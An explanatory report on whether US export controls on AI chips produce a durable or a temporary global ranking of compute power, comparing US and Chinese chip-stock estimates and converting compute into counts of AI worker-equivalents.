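# Whether Compute Denial Creates a Durable or a Temporary International AI Hierarchy

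## What is a compute-based ranking of countries, and what would make it last?

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A compute-based ranking orders countries by how much compute they control. The United States is first by a wide margin, China is second, and every other country has little. Part of this ranking results from compute denial, which means deliberately restricting another country's access to AI chips, the tools that make them, or rented computing power. The United States has done this to China on a large scale since October 2022. Analysts disagree about whether the ranking will last for decades or fade within years, as China learns to make its own chips and AI developers everywhere learn to manage with fewer.

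In January 2025 the Biden administration formally ranked countries by their access to advanced chips. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted them into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, a large middle group, including India, Israel and Poland, could buy limited amounts, and China and Russia could buy none. *Global Compute and National Security*, a 2025 report by Janet Egan for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this "a new global hierarchy for AI chip access". The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025. Chip ownership was lopsided before the rule and has stayed lopsided since, so the ranking that matters is the one set by the chips in countries' data centres.

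### What the chips do, and why a government can withhold them

An AI chip carries out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Developers use these chips for two jobs, training and inference. In training, they pass vast amounts of text or other data through a network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. In inference, they run the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while one copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen. But users ask for billions of answers, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute already went to inference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have since increased the compute used for each answer. A country with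 few chips might therefore complete one big training run but be unable to offer the model to its whole economy.

Chips, data and algorithms are the three technical inputs to AI, and chips are the only one that a government can reliably keep from a rival. Anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Anyone can also copy a trained model once its weights are public. Chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Even a model that never leaves its owner's servers is difficult to withhold by nationality. In 2026 the US government demanded a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and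 Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not identify its foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

A machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips is hard to hide because it draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can. Regulators can also count chips and rate them, usually in H100-equivalents, which express any AI chip's rated computing power as a number of H100s. But US controls assume that somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale and notice if it is diverted through a third country, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls themselves supply no means of doing either.

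Denying compute is feasible because few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs about 90 percent of the graphics processors in AI data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of all AI compute at only somewhat over 60 percent, because Google and Amazon design their own chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the leading designs. To print the finest circuits, it depends on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds it data, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. According to *Data Insights*, a series from the research institute Epoch AI, memory and the packaging step that joins it to the processor limited AI chip output in 2025. Since several of these firms are not American, the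 United States needs its allies' help to cut off the supply.

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most capable AI chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment. It widened the ban in 2023 and again in 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In November 2026 the United States tightened other rules, and Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, described new limits on renting American chips through data centres in third countries.

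### The gaps in chips, in ability and in outcomes

People who argue about "the AI gap" between countries often mean different things. One is the gap in chips. A country's stock is all the working chips it has, and its flow is what it adds each year. The simplest measure of the chip gap is each country's share of the world stock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

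The world stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, about 70 percent of the stock at the end of a year (2.3 parts in every 3.3) is less than a year old. A country that starts the year with 10 percent of the stock would fall to about 6 percent if it got 4 percent of the new chips, but would rise to about 24 percent if it got 30 percent of them. While growth stays this fast, a head start in chips wears off quickly, and the leader has to keep buying chips to stay ahead.

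The gap in ability is the difference in what models can do. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. The capability lag is the time, most naturally measured in months, between a frontier model reaching some level of ability and a follower's model reaching the same level. Egan gives the well-known example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, with roughly equal performance. She adds that DeepSeek is widely thought to have drawn on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If so, part of its catching up did not depend on how many chips it had.

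Another gap is in outcomes, meaning the wealth or military strength that countries gain from AI. It has no agreed unit, and the partial measures conflict. China installs about 52 percent of the world's new industrial robots each year, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which gives it many places to use AI. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Neither number measures military use.

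These gaps can diverge. Suppose, for example, that a leader and a follower each want to train a frontier model and then run it on whatever chips remain.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chips | 100 | 400 |
| Follower's chips | 20 | 40 |
| Chips needed to train a frontier model | 10 | 20 |
| Leader's chips left to run it | 90 | 380 |
| Follower's chips left to run it | 10 | 20 |

The leader's advantage in chips doubles, from 5:1 to 10:1. The follower still has enough chips for the training run in both years, and if its engineers are learning quickly, the capability lag may disappear. But the leader's advantage in chips left over for running the model grows from 9:1 to 19:1. Whether the gap in outcomes also widens depends on what those extra chips are worth. If the follower's 20 remaining chips cover the most valuable jobs, the leader's additional 360 may add little.

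If training in Year 2 took 50 chips instead of 20, however, the follower could not do it at all, and the ability gap would reopen.

Something like the pattern in the table seems to have occurred in 2025. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, while the United States kept roughly ten times China's compute. The chip gap was widening over the same period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and found that their share had been falling.

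*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the November 2026 rule as aiming to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. But of all the uses of compute, a single training run is the one a shortage is least likely to prevent, at least until runs get much bigger. Heim thinks that if training clusters keep growing, controls "may eventually bite harder", since replacing 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s could, by his estimate, take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips.

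### What "durable" means

A ranking is fully durable if it holds for ten years or more and would continue to hold if the United States lifted all its compute controls. It is temporary if the follower closes the gap within a few years, whether or not the controls remain. A gap that stays open for fifteen years only because officials keep renewing the controls falls between the two. It would be long-lived, but a new president could end it, and the rules of January and November 2026 moved policy in opposite directions.

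Ten years is a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but a decade is a common estimate of how long a country would need to build a leading-edge chip industry from scratch. If a gap lasts longer than that, something other than the time it takes to build factories must explain it.

The question about the end of the controls is harder, because we have to guess what the ranking would look like if denial had never happened. For most countries it would probably look much the same. The United States and China account for about 82 percent of recent compute. Most other countries have been free to buy compute, and their low rank has more to do with money and with who invested early. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't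 use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. No export rule keeps France from spending on that scale. Tang reports that Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries do face extra licence requirements under the November 2026 rule, but those came too late to explain their current rank.

China is the country where denial plausibly makes a large difference. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem but the chip bans were. DeepSeek is well funded, though, and Chinese AI companies in general earn so much less than their American rivals that they would probably have bought fewer chips even in an open market. So denial explains part of the Chinese gap, and only that part would start to close when the controls ended.

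The same caution applies to attributing China's own chip industry to the controls. Sastry and colleagues cite the view that China was working towards independence in chips long before October 2022. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive. If that is right, the controls account only for the extra speed, and the factories would remain if the controls were lifted.

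### A lead that feeds itself, or a lead that wears out

Egan argues that a compute lead grows. More chips let a company train stronger models, serve more users and spend more computation on each answer. They also let its researchers run more experiments and generate more training data. The company uses the results to build its next models, which it can use internally before release. She concludes that countries with strong compute ecosystems will probably keep a "significant and self-reinforcing advantage". She expects the ability gap to widen if technical trends hold and the controls increasingly hinder China.

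The argument is incomplete because the follower runs the same loop with fewer chips. If both countries' stocks triple every year, the gap between them also triples, but the ratio stays the same. For a lead to feed itself in the strong sense, having more compute must make the leader grow at a faster *rate* than the follower, by enough to outweigh the follower's ability to copy. Egan herself is less sure than the phrase suggests. She warns that the current American lead "may be short-lived" unless Washington does more to spread American AI abroad.

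In Heim's version, the advantage comes from running more AI systems, so it could exist even with a capability lag of zero. He compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make it cheaply or in volume. Heim also describes AI systems as "virtual employees", whose number depends on the chips available to run them. With ten times the compute, the United States could put about ten times as many to work, and the benefit "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". The argument depends on the millionth AI worker being worth nearly as much as the first, and on firms finding work for all of them.

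Julian Gretzinger offers a more sweeping version in *The Compute Bloc*, an openly speculative essay. He divides states into four tiers, from those that control chip design and manufacture down to those that only buy AI as a service. He argues that competition will not erode the tiers, because a leading-edge factory takes "a decade and a fortune" to reproduce. That is a reason to expect slow change at the top of the supply chain, but a weak reason to expect no change, since China has the money and has been working on this for years.

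The opposing claim is that denial gives only a short lead and speeds up the development of substitutes. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst, argues this in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025. He accepts that the controls make it harder for Chinese firms to get large quantities of advanced chips, but says that "this pressure will ease over time as domestic sources ramp up". He says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now more or less concedes that the controls have been an "accelerant" to Chinese technology. He adds that some supporters of the controls now admit a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear, and he expects China's chip industry to have advanced enormously by then.

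The chip shortage may also have changed how Chinese developers work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes them turning to compute-efficient models and software optimisation under the controls, alongside higher costs and more uncertainty. These efficiency gains shorten the capability lag without requiring more chips.

Triolo and Heim are partly arguing about different gaps, one in models and one in chips. Triolo points to DeepSeek as a sign that denial is failing, but Heim, who supports the controls, had already granted that Chinese models would catch up. They do disagree about chips, and the estimates so far support Heim. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028. The domestic sources Triolo cites are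 increasing production, but Nvidia is increasing it faster. These estimates stop at 2028, so they cannot settle what happens in the 2030s, the period that Triolo's objection about the decade-long wait concerned.

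## How is AI computing power divided among countries today?

Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of October 2026 gives the United States 72 percent of recent AI compute, China about 10 percent, and all other countries the remaining 18 percent. Epoch AI's ownership data, however, give Chinese companies about half of China's customs-based share, while CSIS has published totals in which China has almost a third as many chips as the United States. The American lead over China could therefore be 3:1 or 14:1, depending on the source. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the estimates count.

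### Where the chips are, and who owns them

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips appear in trade records when they are shipped. Epoch AI's customs method relies on these records, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study. Epoch AI then adds an estimate of the chips that China makes for itself. It assigns chips to the country where they are located, whoever owns them, so a Microsoft data centre in Finland would count as Finnish.

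何 also reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but 10 percent of its compute. If both figures are right, the average chip in China has roughly half the rated computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips, partly because export controls keep them from getting stronger ones.

Epoch AI instead estimates ownership from sales. It works out how many chips Nvidia, AMD and other sellers have delivered, mainly from their revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. It rates each chip by its peak rate of 8-bit operations, compared with an H100. By this measure, the five big American companies hold 71 percent of the total and all Chinese companies together hold just over 5 percent, a ratio of about 14 to 1 that excludes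 other American owners.

The margins of error are large. Epoch AI estimates that Google's in-house chips provide between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of compute, and the 1.4 million difference between those figures is larger than China's total.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, gives the smallest estimate of the US lead over China, with 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China. These figures are projections for the end of 2025, based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and they count all chips equally regardless of performance. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips are H20s and similar models, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. An H20 has around 15 percent of an H100's rated arithmetic power, so these 1.9 million chips amount to less than 300,000 H100e. Harithas acknowledges that the gap in compute is larger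 than the gap in chip numbers.

Harithas also gives a much larger ratio, calculating that five American AI developers would have about 8,840 exaflops by the end of 2024, roughly 30 times the 300 exaflops that China was aiming for in its national computing network. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) He rates an H100 at four petaflops, or 0.004 exaflops. That is twice the 8-bit rating Epoch AI uses and about four times the chip's rating for slower, more precise 16-bit arithmetic. If the Chinese target refers to 16-bit operations, as China's official totals often do, the ratio is closer to seven.

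Smuggling explains much of the difference between Epoch AI's two estimates, because the ownership data exclude smuggled chips while customs data may include some of them. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Google's 5 million H100e were about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, which implies that the world had about 20 million and China legally had about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's share to about 8 percent, not far from the customs figure. The five American companies then have about 8 times as much computing power as China, down from 14 times.

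| Estimate | What it counts | Smuggled chips | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs data | Compute by location, delivered since 2022 | Probably some | 7:1 |
| Epoch AI, ownership data | Compute by owner, end of 2025 | No | 14:1 |
| Ownership data plus median smuggling estimate | Compute by owner, end of 2025 | Yes | 8:1 |
| CSIS | Number of chips, projected for end of 2025 | No | 3:1 |

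Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The American lead is about 11:1 at the low end of that estimate and about 5:1 at the high end. That range is defensible, and the best single guess is seven or eight to one. The writer Dan Wang also uses a figure of roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026.

Chinese statistics provide a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate from sales. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops of 16-bit AI compute in June 2025, and that the market-research firm IDC expected 1,037 by year's end. At about one petaflop per H100, IDC's figure equals just over a million H100e, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. The match could be partly luck, since Chinese planners may not count the same chips, but it makes a very large hidden stock of domestic chips less likely.

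None of the estimates in the table counts the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent toward China's total. If a Chinese developer rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, those chips count toward Malaysia's total by location and the cloud company's total by ownership. Epoch AI likewise limits its smuggling estimate to chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies must therefore use more compute than they own, though how much more is unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate series on use, but it covers the leading developers rather than whole countries. In a ranking meant to last, rented chips should probably count for less than owned ones, because a rule change can suddenly end a renter's access.

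### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei runs a large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, filled with its own Ascend chips. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger at 81,000 H100e, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. That is roughly as much compute as all Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

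Epoch AI worked this out largely from satellite images. Many satellites photograph different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. When analysts saw these smears above the cooling towers of a finished building, they concluded that the chips inside were running. They estimated the building's power use from its cooling equipment and company disclosures, then converted the power into compute using the efficiency of the Ascend chips they believe Huawei installed.

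Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building opened by June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. A second had opened by May 2026 and a third by August, which brought the site to its present size. Epoch AI expects a fourth to take it to 104,000 H100e in December 2026.

Expansion slows after that, with only one more building under construction in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 and raise the total to 141,000 H100e. One report mentions an eventual 50 buildings, but Huawei has not confirmed this.

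The site also uses a lot of electricity for its computing power. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with roughly 1.25 kilowatts for a machine built from actual H100s. The $6.4 billion cost works out to $79,000 per H100e. Based on Epoch AI's projections, the 2028 building will cost about 75 percent more per H100e, though this unit measures only arithmetic performance and would miss any improvement in the new chips' memory.

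Harithas argues against comparing national totals, because China only needs to gather enough chips in one place for one developer to train a leading model. He thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American ones at the time, and could later match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* similarly argues that China could gain a lot by pooling its chips, since both countries spread theirs among many firms. It estimates that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent.

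Horinger is weak evidence that this is happening. It is smaller, in H100e, than the 100,000-chip cluster Harithas used as his benchmark, and Colossus 2 is more than ten times that size. But Horinger may not be China's largest site, and Harithas expects China to hide some of its biggest projects, perhaps inside aluminium smelters or other places that already use a lot of power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound for a similar reason.

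### Whether the American lead is still growing

Tao cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that gave China about 15 percent of world AI compute, compared with 10 percent in the October 2026 estimate. The difference does not establish that China's share fell, because the estimates used different methods, the earlier one based on a list of known clusters and the later one on customs records.

Ownership data show that the five big American companies increased their share of AI computing power from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, while China's share fell.

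The customs data are less clear. According to 何, the United States received 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, up from 72 percent over the whole period since 2022. If China still received a tenth of the new compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute in new chips was about 8:1, barely above the existing 7:1, and most of the increase in the American share came from third countries. If China's share fell too, the ratio rose much more.

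The AI Futures Project did not expect the compute gap between America and China to widen. It estimated the existing gap at about five to one, and Chinese companies were reportedly spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, so the new chips would leave the ratio roughly unchanged. This assumes that a dollar buys as much compute in China as in America, which seems optimistic given how weak the legally available chips were.

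The ratio probably widened through 2024 and 2025 and was still widening slowly in mid-2026. Large sales of Nvidia's H200 under the looser rules of January 2026 could reverse that within a year.

### Other countries: few have risen and several have fallen

In 2020 Japan had the world's fastest supercomputer, Fugaku. Governments and universities paid for most such machines then, and Japan, Germany and Britain all ranked well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that by 2025 the three countries had become marginal in AI computing. They fell behind because American technology companies began building much larger machines for commercial use, and no company in those countries spent on the same scale. Export controls played no part in this shift, the clearest in the ranking since about 2019.

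Europe is now far behind the United States. In June 2026, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, estimated that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined had less compute than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI sites in operation, though all three surely have AI chips in smaller or unreported facilities. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026), the 60 or so largest sites, three of which are in China, account for only about 27 percent of deployed AI compute, so a list of the largest sites misses most of the world's AI chips.

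Australia and France plan data center sites that would draw a gigawatt or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect these to match, at best, what the leading companies built years earlier.

Their report also includes a financial model of where a new data centre would earn the best return. The United States and the United Arab Emirates come first, mainly because developers finish big projects fastest there. Germany, where developers wait longest for a grid connection, comes last. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value, which is more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled.

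Small changes in construction speed change countries' rankings considerably in this model. With a one-year delay, the United States falls to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. If war in the Middle East delayed projects in the Emirates by eighteen months, they would fall to fourth. Such a delay is plausible, since Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could slow data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

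These rankings measure how attractive a country is for the next project and are a poor guide to how many chips it already has. They suggest that positions in the middle of the table can change much more easily than those at the top. India or Finland could overtake Germany within a few years, but neither could approach the United States without attracting a large part of all new investment.

A country that hosts chips does not necessarily control them. If an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates gain some tax revenue, jobs and perhaps a say over how it is used, but the company decides who rents the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also warns that a machine's location does not show who uses it. A country can therefore rise in a ranking by location while its own firms remain as dependent as before. This may be the usual outcome for the Gulf states, whose strategy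 is to offer energy and capital to foreign developers.

### Why poorer countries have so little

If the United States dropped all its chip controls tomorrow, China would buy more chips, and so would Russia if it could afford them, while Malawi would buy about as many as it does now.

Almost $1 trillion a year goes into data centres. To get 1 percent of that, a country would have to attract about $10 billion, roughly what Malawi's economy produces in a year, and it would have to attract more the next year to keep the same share. Foreign investors could supply the money, but they want quick access to reliable power, and hundreds of millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity.

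Low wages and cheap land have helped poorer countries win other industries, but they do little to attract AI data centres. Chips and the equipment around them make up most of a data centre's cost, and their prices are about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that differences in labour and land costs hardly affect the return. Cheap electricity helps more, but they calculate that a company should be willing to pay double American power prices to open one year earlier. A slow grid operator therefore makes a country less attractive, even if it has abundant hydropower.

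The loss of skilled researchers probably makes the problem worse. Wang notes that AI researchers leave China for the United States for both higher pay and access to more compute. A country with lower salaries and almost no chips presumably finds it even harder to keep its researchers.

Compute denial has mattered more for some countries in between. The Biden administration's limits on chip exports to a middle tier of countries never took effect, but since 2023 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which both had the money to buy them. The controls probably delayed their purchases and gave Washington a say in who would run the data centres.

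Denial accounts for almost none of the gap in computing power for low-income countries, and most of them would stay near the bottom if the controls ended. It explains part of the gap for the Gulf states, mostly through delays.

### What projections to 2031 assume

The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the world's stock grows at that rate from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031, chips in place at the start of that period would make up only about 1 percent of the 2031 stock, and more than four-fifths would date from 2030 and 2031. National shares in 2031 would depend mostly on which countries can buy chips in those two years.

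Today's shares matter more if growth slows. If total computing power grew by only 30 percent a year, chips installed by the end of 2026 would still provide about a quarter of it in 2031, less whatever had worn out. An investment slump would tend to preserve the present ranking, at least for a while, whereas a continued boom would leave it open to change.

IDC has the gloomiest projection for China. Tao reports that IDC expects Chinese AI compute to reach 2,782 exaflops by 2028, growing about 39 percent a year from its figure for the end of 2025. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, China's share would fall from 10 percent to below 2 percent. Either IDC is much too cautious or China will soon be unable to compete in total compute. Horinger is consistent with both possibilities, since it grew far faster than IDC's rate up to 2026 but has only one building in progress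 for 2027.

Projections based on announced projects include American plans but not Chinese ones. The Federal Reserve charted planned AI clusters up to 2030 but left China out for lack of information, and it added smaller projects with no stated opening date to the 2030 total. Calculating national shares from such a chart would overstate the American share, perhaps by a lot. Some announced projects will also open late or never open.

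Export policy could outweigh all of these factors. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how much new compute each country would get in 2026 under different export rules. With a complete ban on American chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much as China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's leading chip, the United States would gain less than four times as much.

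The two cases can be extended to 2031 by assuming that the United States takes 75 percent of the world's new compute every year. At 31:1, China would get about 2.4 percent of new chips and end the period with about that share of the world's stock. At 4:1, it would end with about 19 percent, nearly twice its present share. Policy is unlikely to stay unchanged for five years in either case, and the low case leaves out smuggling and any breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking. Even in the high case, the United States would have four times as much compute as China, and all other countries would share the remaining 6 percent.

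## Does a country's stock of chips set the size of its AI workforce?

An AI agent is a system that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. If agents can do people's jobs, a country with more chips can run more AI workers. Heim's case for the American lead, in his RAND commentary, depends on this conversion of chips into labour. The think tank IAPS is more cautious in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, saying that compute "may even become directly convertible into many forms of cognitive labor" over the coming decade or decades.

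In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. For each kind of work, Restrepo adds human labour to AI's contribution, which is the compute assigned to that work divided by the compute needed per unit of it. As compute expands, total output becomes a linear function of compute and labour, and its growth comes from compute. This is about the strongest case for treating chips as workers, but it assumes that AI can do all of this work.

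A simpler version of the formula gives a headcount:

AI workers = compute available for inference × utilisation ÷ compute needed per worker-equivalent

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes to useful work. A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI output that matches one person's normal working day, and nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much compute that takes.

### How many workers could one company run?

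Epoch AI attempted this calculation for OpenAI, using figures from around September 2025. It measured work in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word.

OpenAI then had perhaps 1.1 million H100e, of which about 480,000 ran models for users. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5 to 30 percent and estimated that these could perform around 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI estimated from ChatGPT's message counts that GPT-5 produced about 20 trillion tokens a day. Its combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion.

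The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But when the research group METR gave GPT-5 software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on each. At that rate OpenAI had the equivalent of only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

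The task-based conversion seems better because it measures finished work, though it covers only software tasks. Seven million is a tiny fraction of the world's workforce of billions, but hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people the leading AI companies employ.

An older method divides the available compute by the compute a human brain uses. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for about 100,000 brains, some 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's median. (Epoch AI gives the difference as 500 times, which does not match its own figures.) That total assumes the brains work around the clock, and counting eight-hour shifts instead raises it to about 350,000, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The brain is a poor measure for today's systems, because the compute GPT-5 uses for a day's work need not be related to the compute a brain uses.

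Forecasters had made similar estimates before. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, assumed that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it. He put the training run at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, those chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI could do any remote job. Both expected bigger training clusters, but Davidson thought each token would need more compute as models grew, while Aschenbrenner thought better algorithms would cancel the increase. The methods tried so far give the first AI able to do any professional's work a population between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions.

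A blogger's estimate from early 2026, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, is that the whole world's compute could support 6.8 million digital employees. That is slightly fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone, although it is based on more than seven times as many inference chips.

### Two countries with a 7:1 ratio in compute

Suppose a leader has 14 million H100e and a follower has 2 million, roughly the American lead over China, and each uses half its chips for inference. Epoch AI's median works out to about 15 workers per inference H100e.

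| Assumption | Workers per H100e | Leader's AI workers | Follower's AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based method | 0.2 | 1.4 million | 0.2 million |
| Bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 0.8 | 5.6 million | 0.8 million |
| Epoch AI's median | 15 | 105 million | 15 million |
| Top of Epoch AI's interval | 625 | 4.4 billion | 625 million |

The leader's AI workforce might be smaller than the population of a large city or larger than half of humanity, depending on how many AI workers each chip can support. That number is unknown, but the ratio between the two countries' workforces stays at 7:1 because the same number multiplies both chip stocks. The ratio would change if the countries used their chips differently or ran different models.

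A fixed training cost widens the ratio. If each country set aside 1 million H100e for training and experiments, 7:1 would become 13:1.

Differences in utilisation could matter almost as much. If the follower kept its chips 30 percent busy and the leader managed only 10 percent, the 7:1 ratio would shrink to 2.3:1. A shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to waste less, although Heim points out that they have nothing to match Nvidia's software and networking for running large clusters.

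H100-equivalents may also understate how well China's chips can run AI agents. When an agent works with a long document or history, the chip's memory speed usually limits it more than arithmetic speed does, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Heim lists even the H20 among chips with "deployment-optimized performance". A country with many H20s could therefore run more workers than its total in H100-equivalents suggests.

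Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence that Chinese developers get more out of each unit of compute, since advances in one country soon reach the other. It is therefore fair to start by assuming equal efficiency, but individual models vary a lot. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 used almost four times the median number of tokens on a standard set of tests and averaged 45 minutes per task. If the leader's model needed four times as much compute per job as its rival's, a 7:1 lead in chips would give it less than a 2:1 lead in workers, though those workers would probably be better.

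The absolute numbers will soon be out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The ratio between countries would not change if both got the improvements at the same time. But algorithms account for about a threefold gain each year, and a follower that received those gains a year late would face a gap of 21:1.

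### Hiring AI workers from abroad

A firm in Kenya can use an AI model that runs in Virginia, so a country needs money, rather than its own chips, to employ AI workers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. The blogger's full-time digital employee produces 57.6 million tokens a month, which would cost about $2,300. That would be cheap for an American software company, but in much of the world the same money would pay several office workers for a month.

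Chips abroad can also enlarge the leader's AI workforce. A company whose agents could do any remote job could turn rented compute directly into revenue, so it could outbid almost every other customer for chips in any country that let it. Existing contracts and the time employers need to decide to buy the agents' work would slow this down. Still, the number of chips in the United States might considerably understate the AI workforce that American companies could run.

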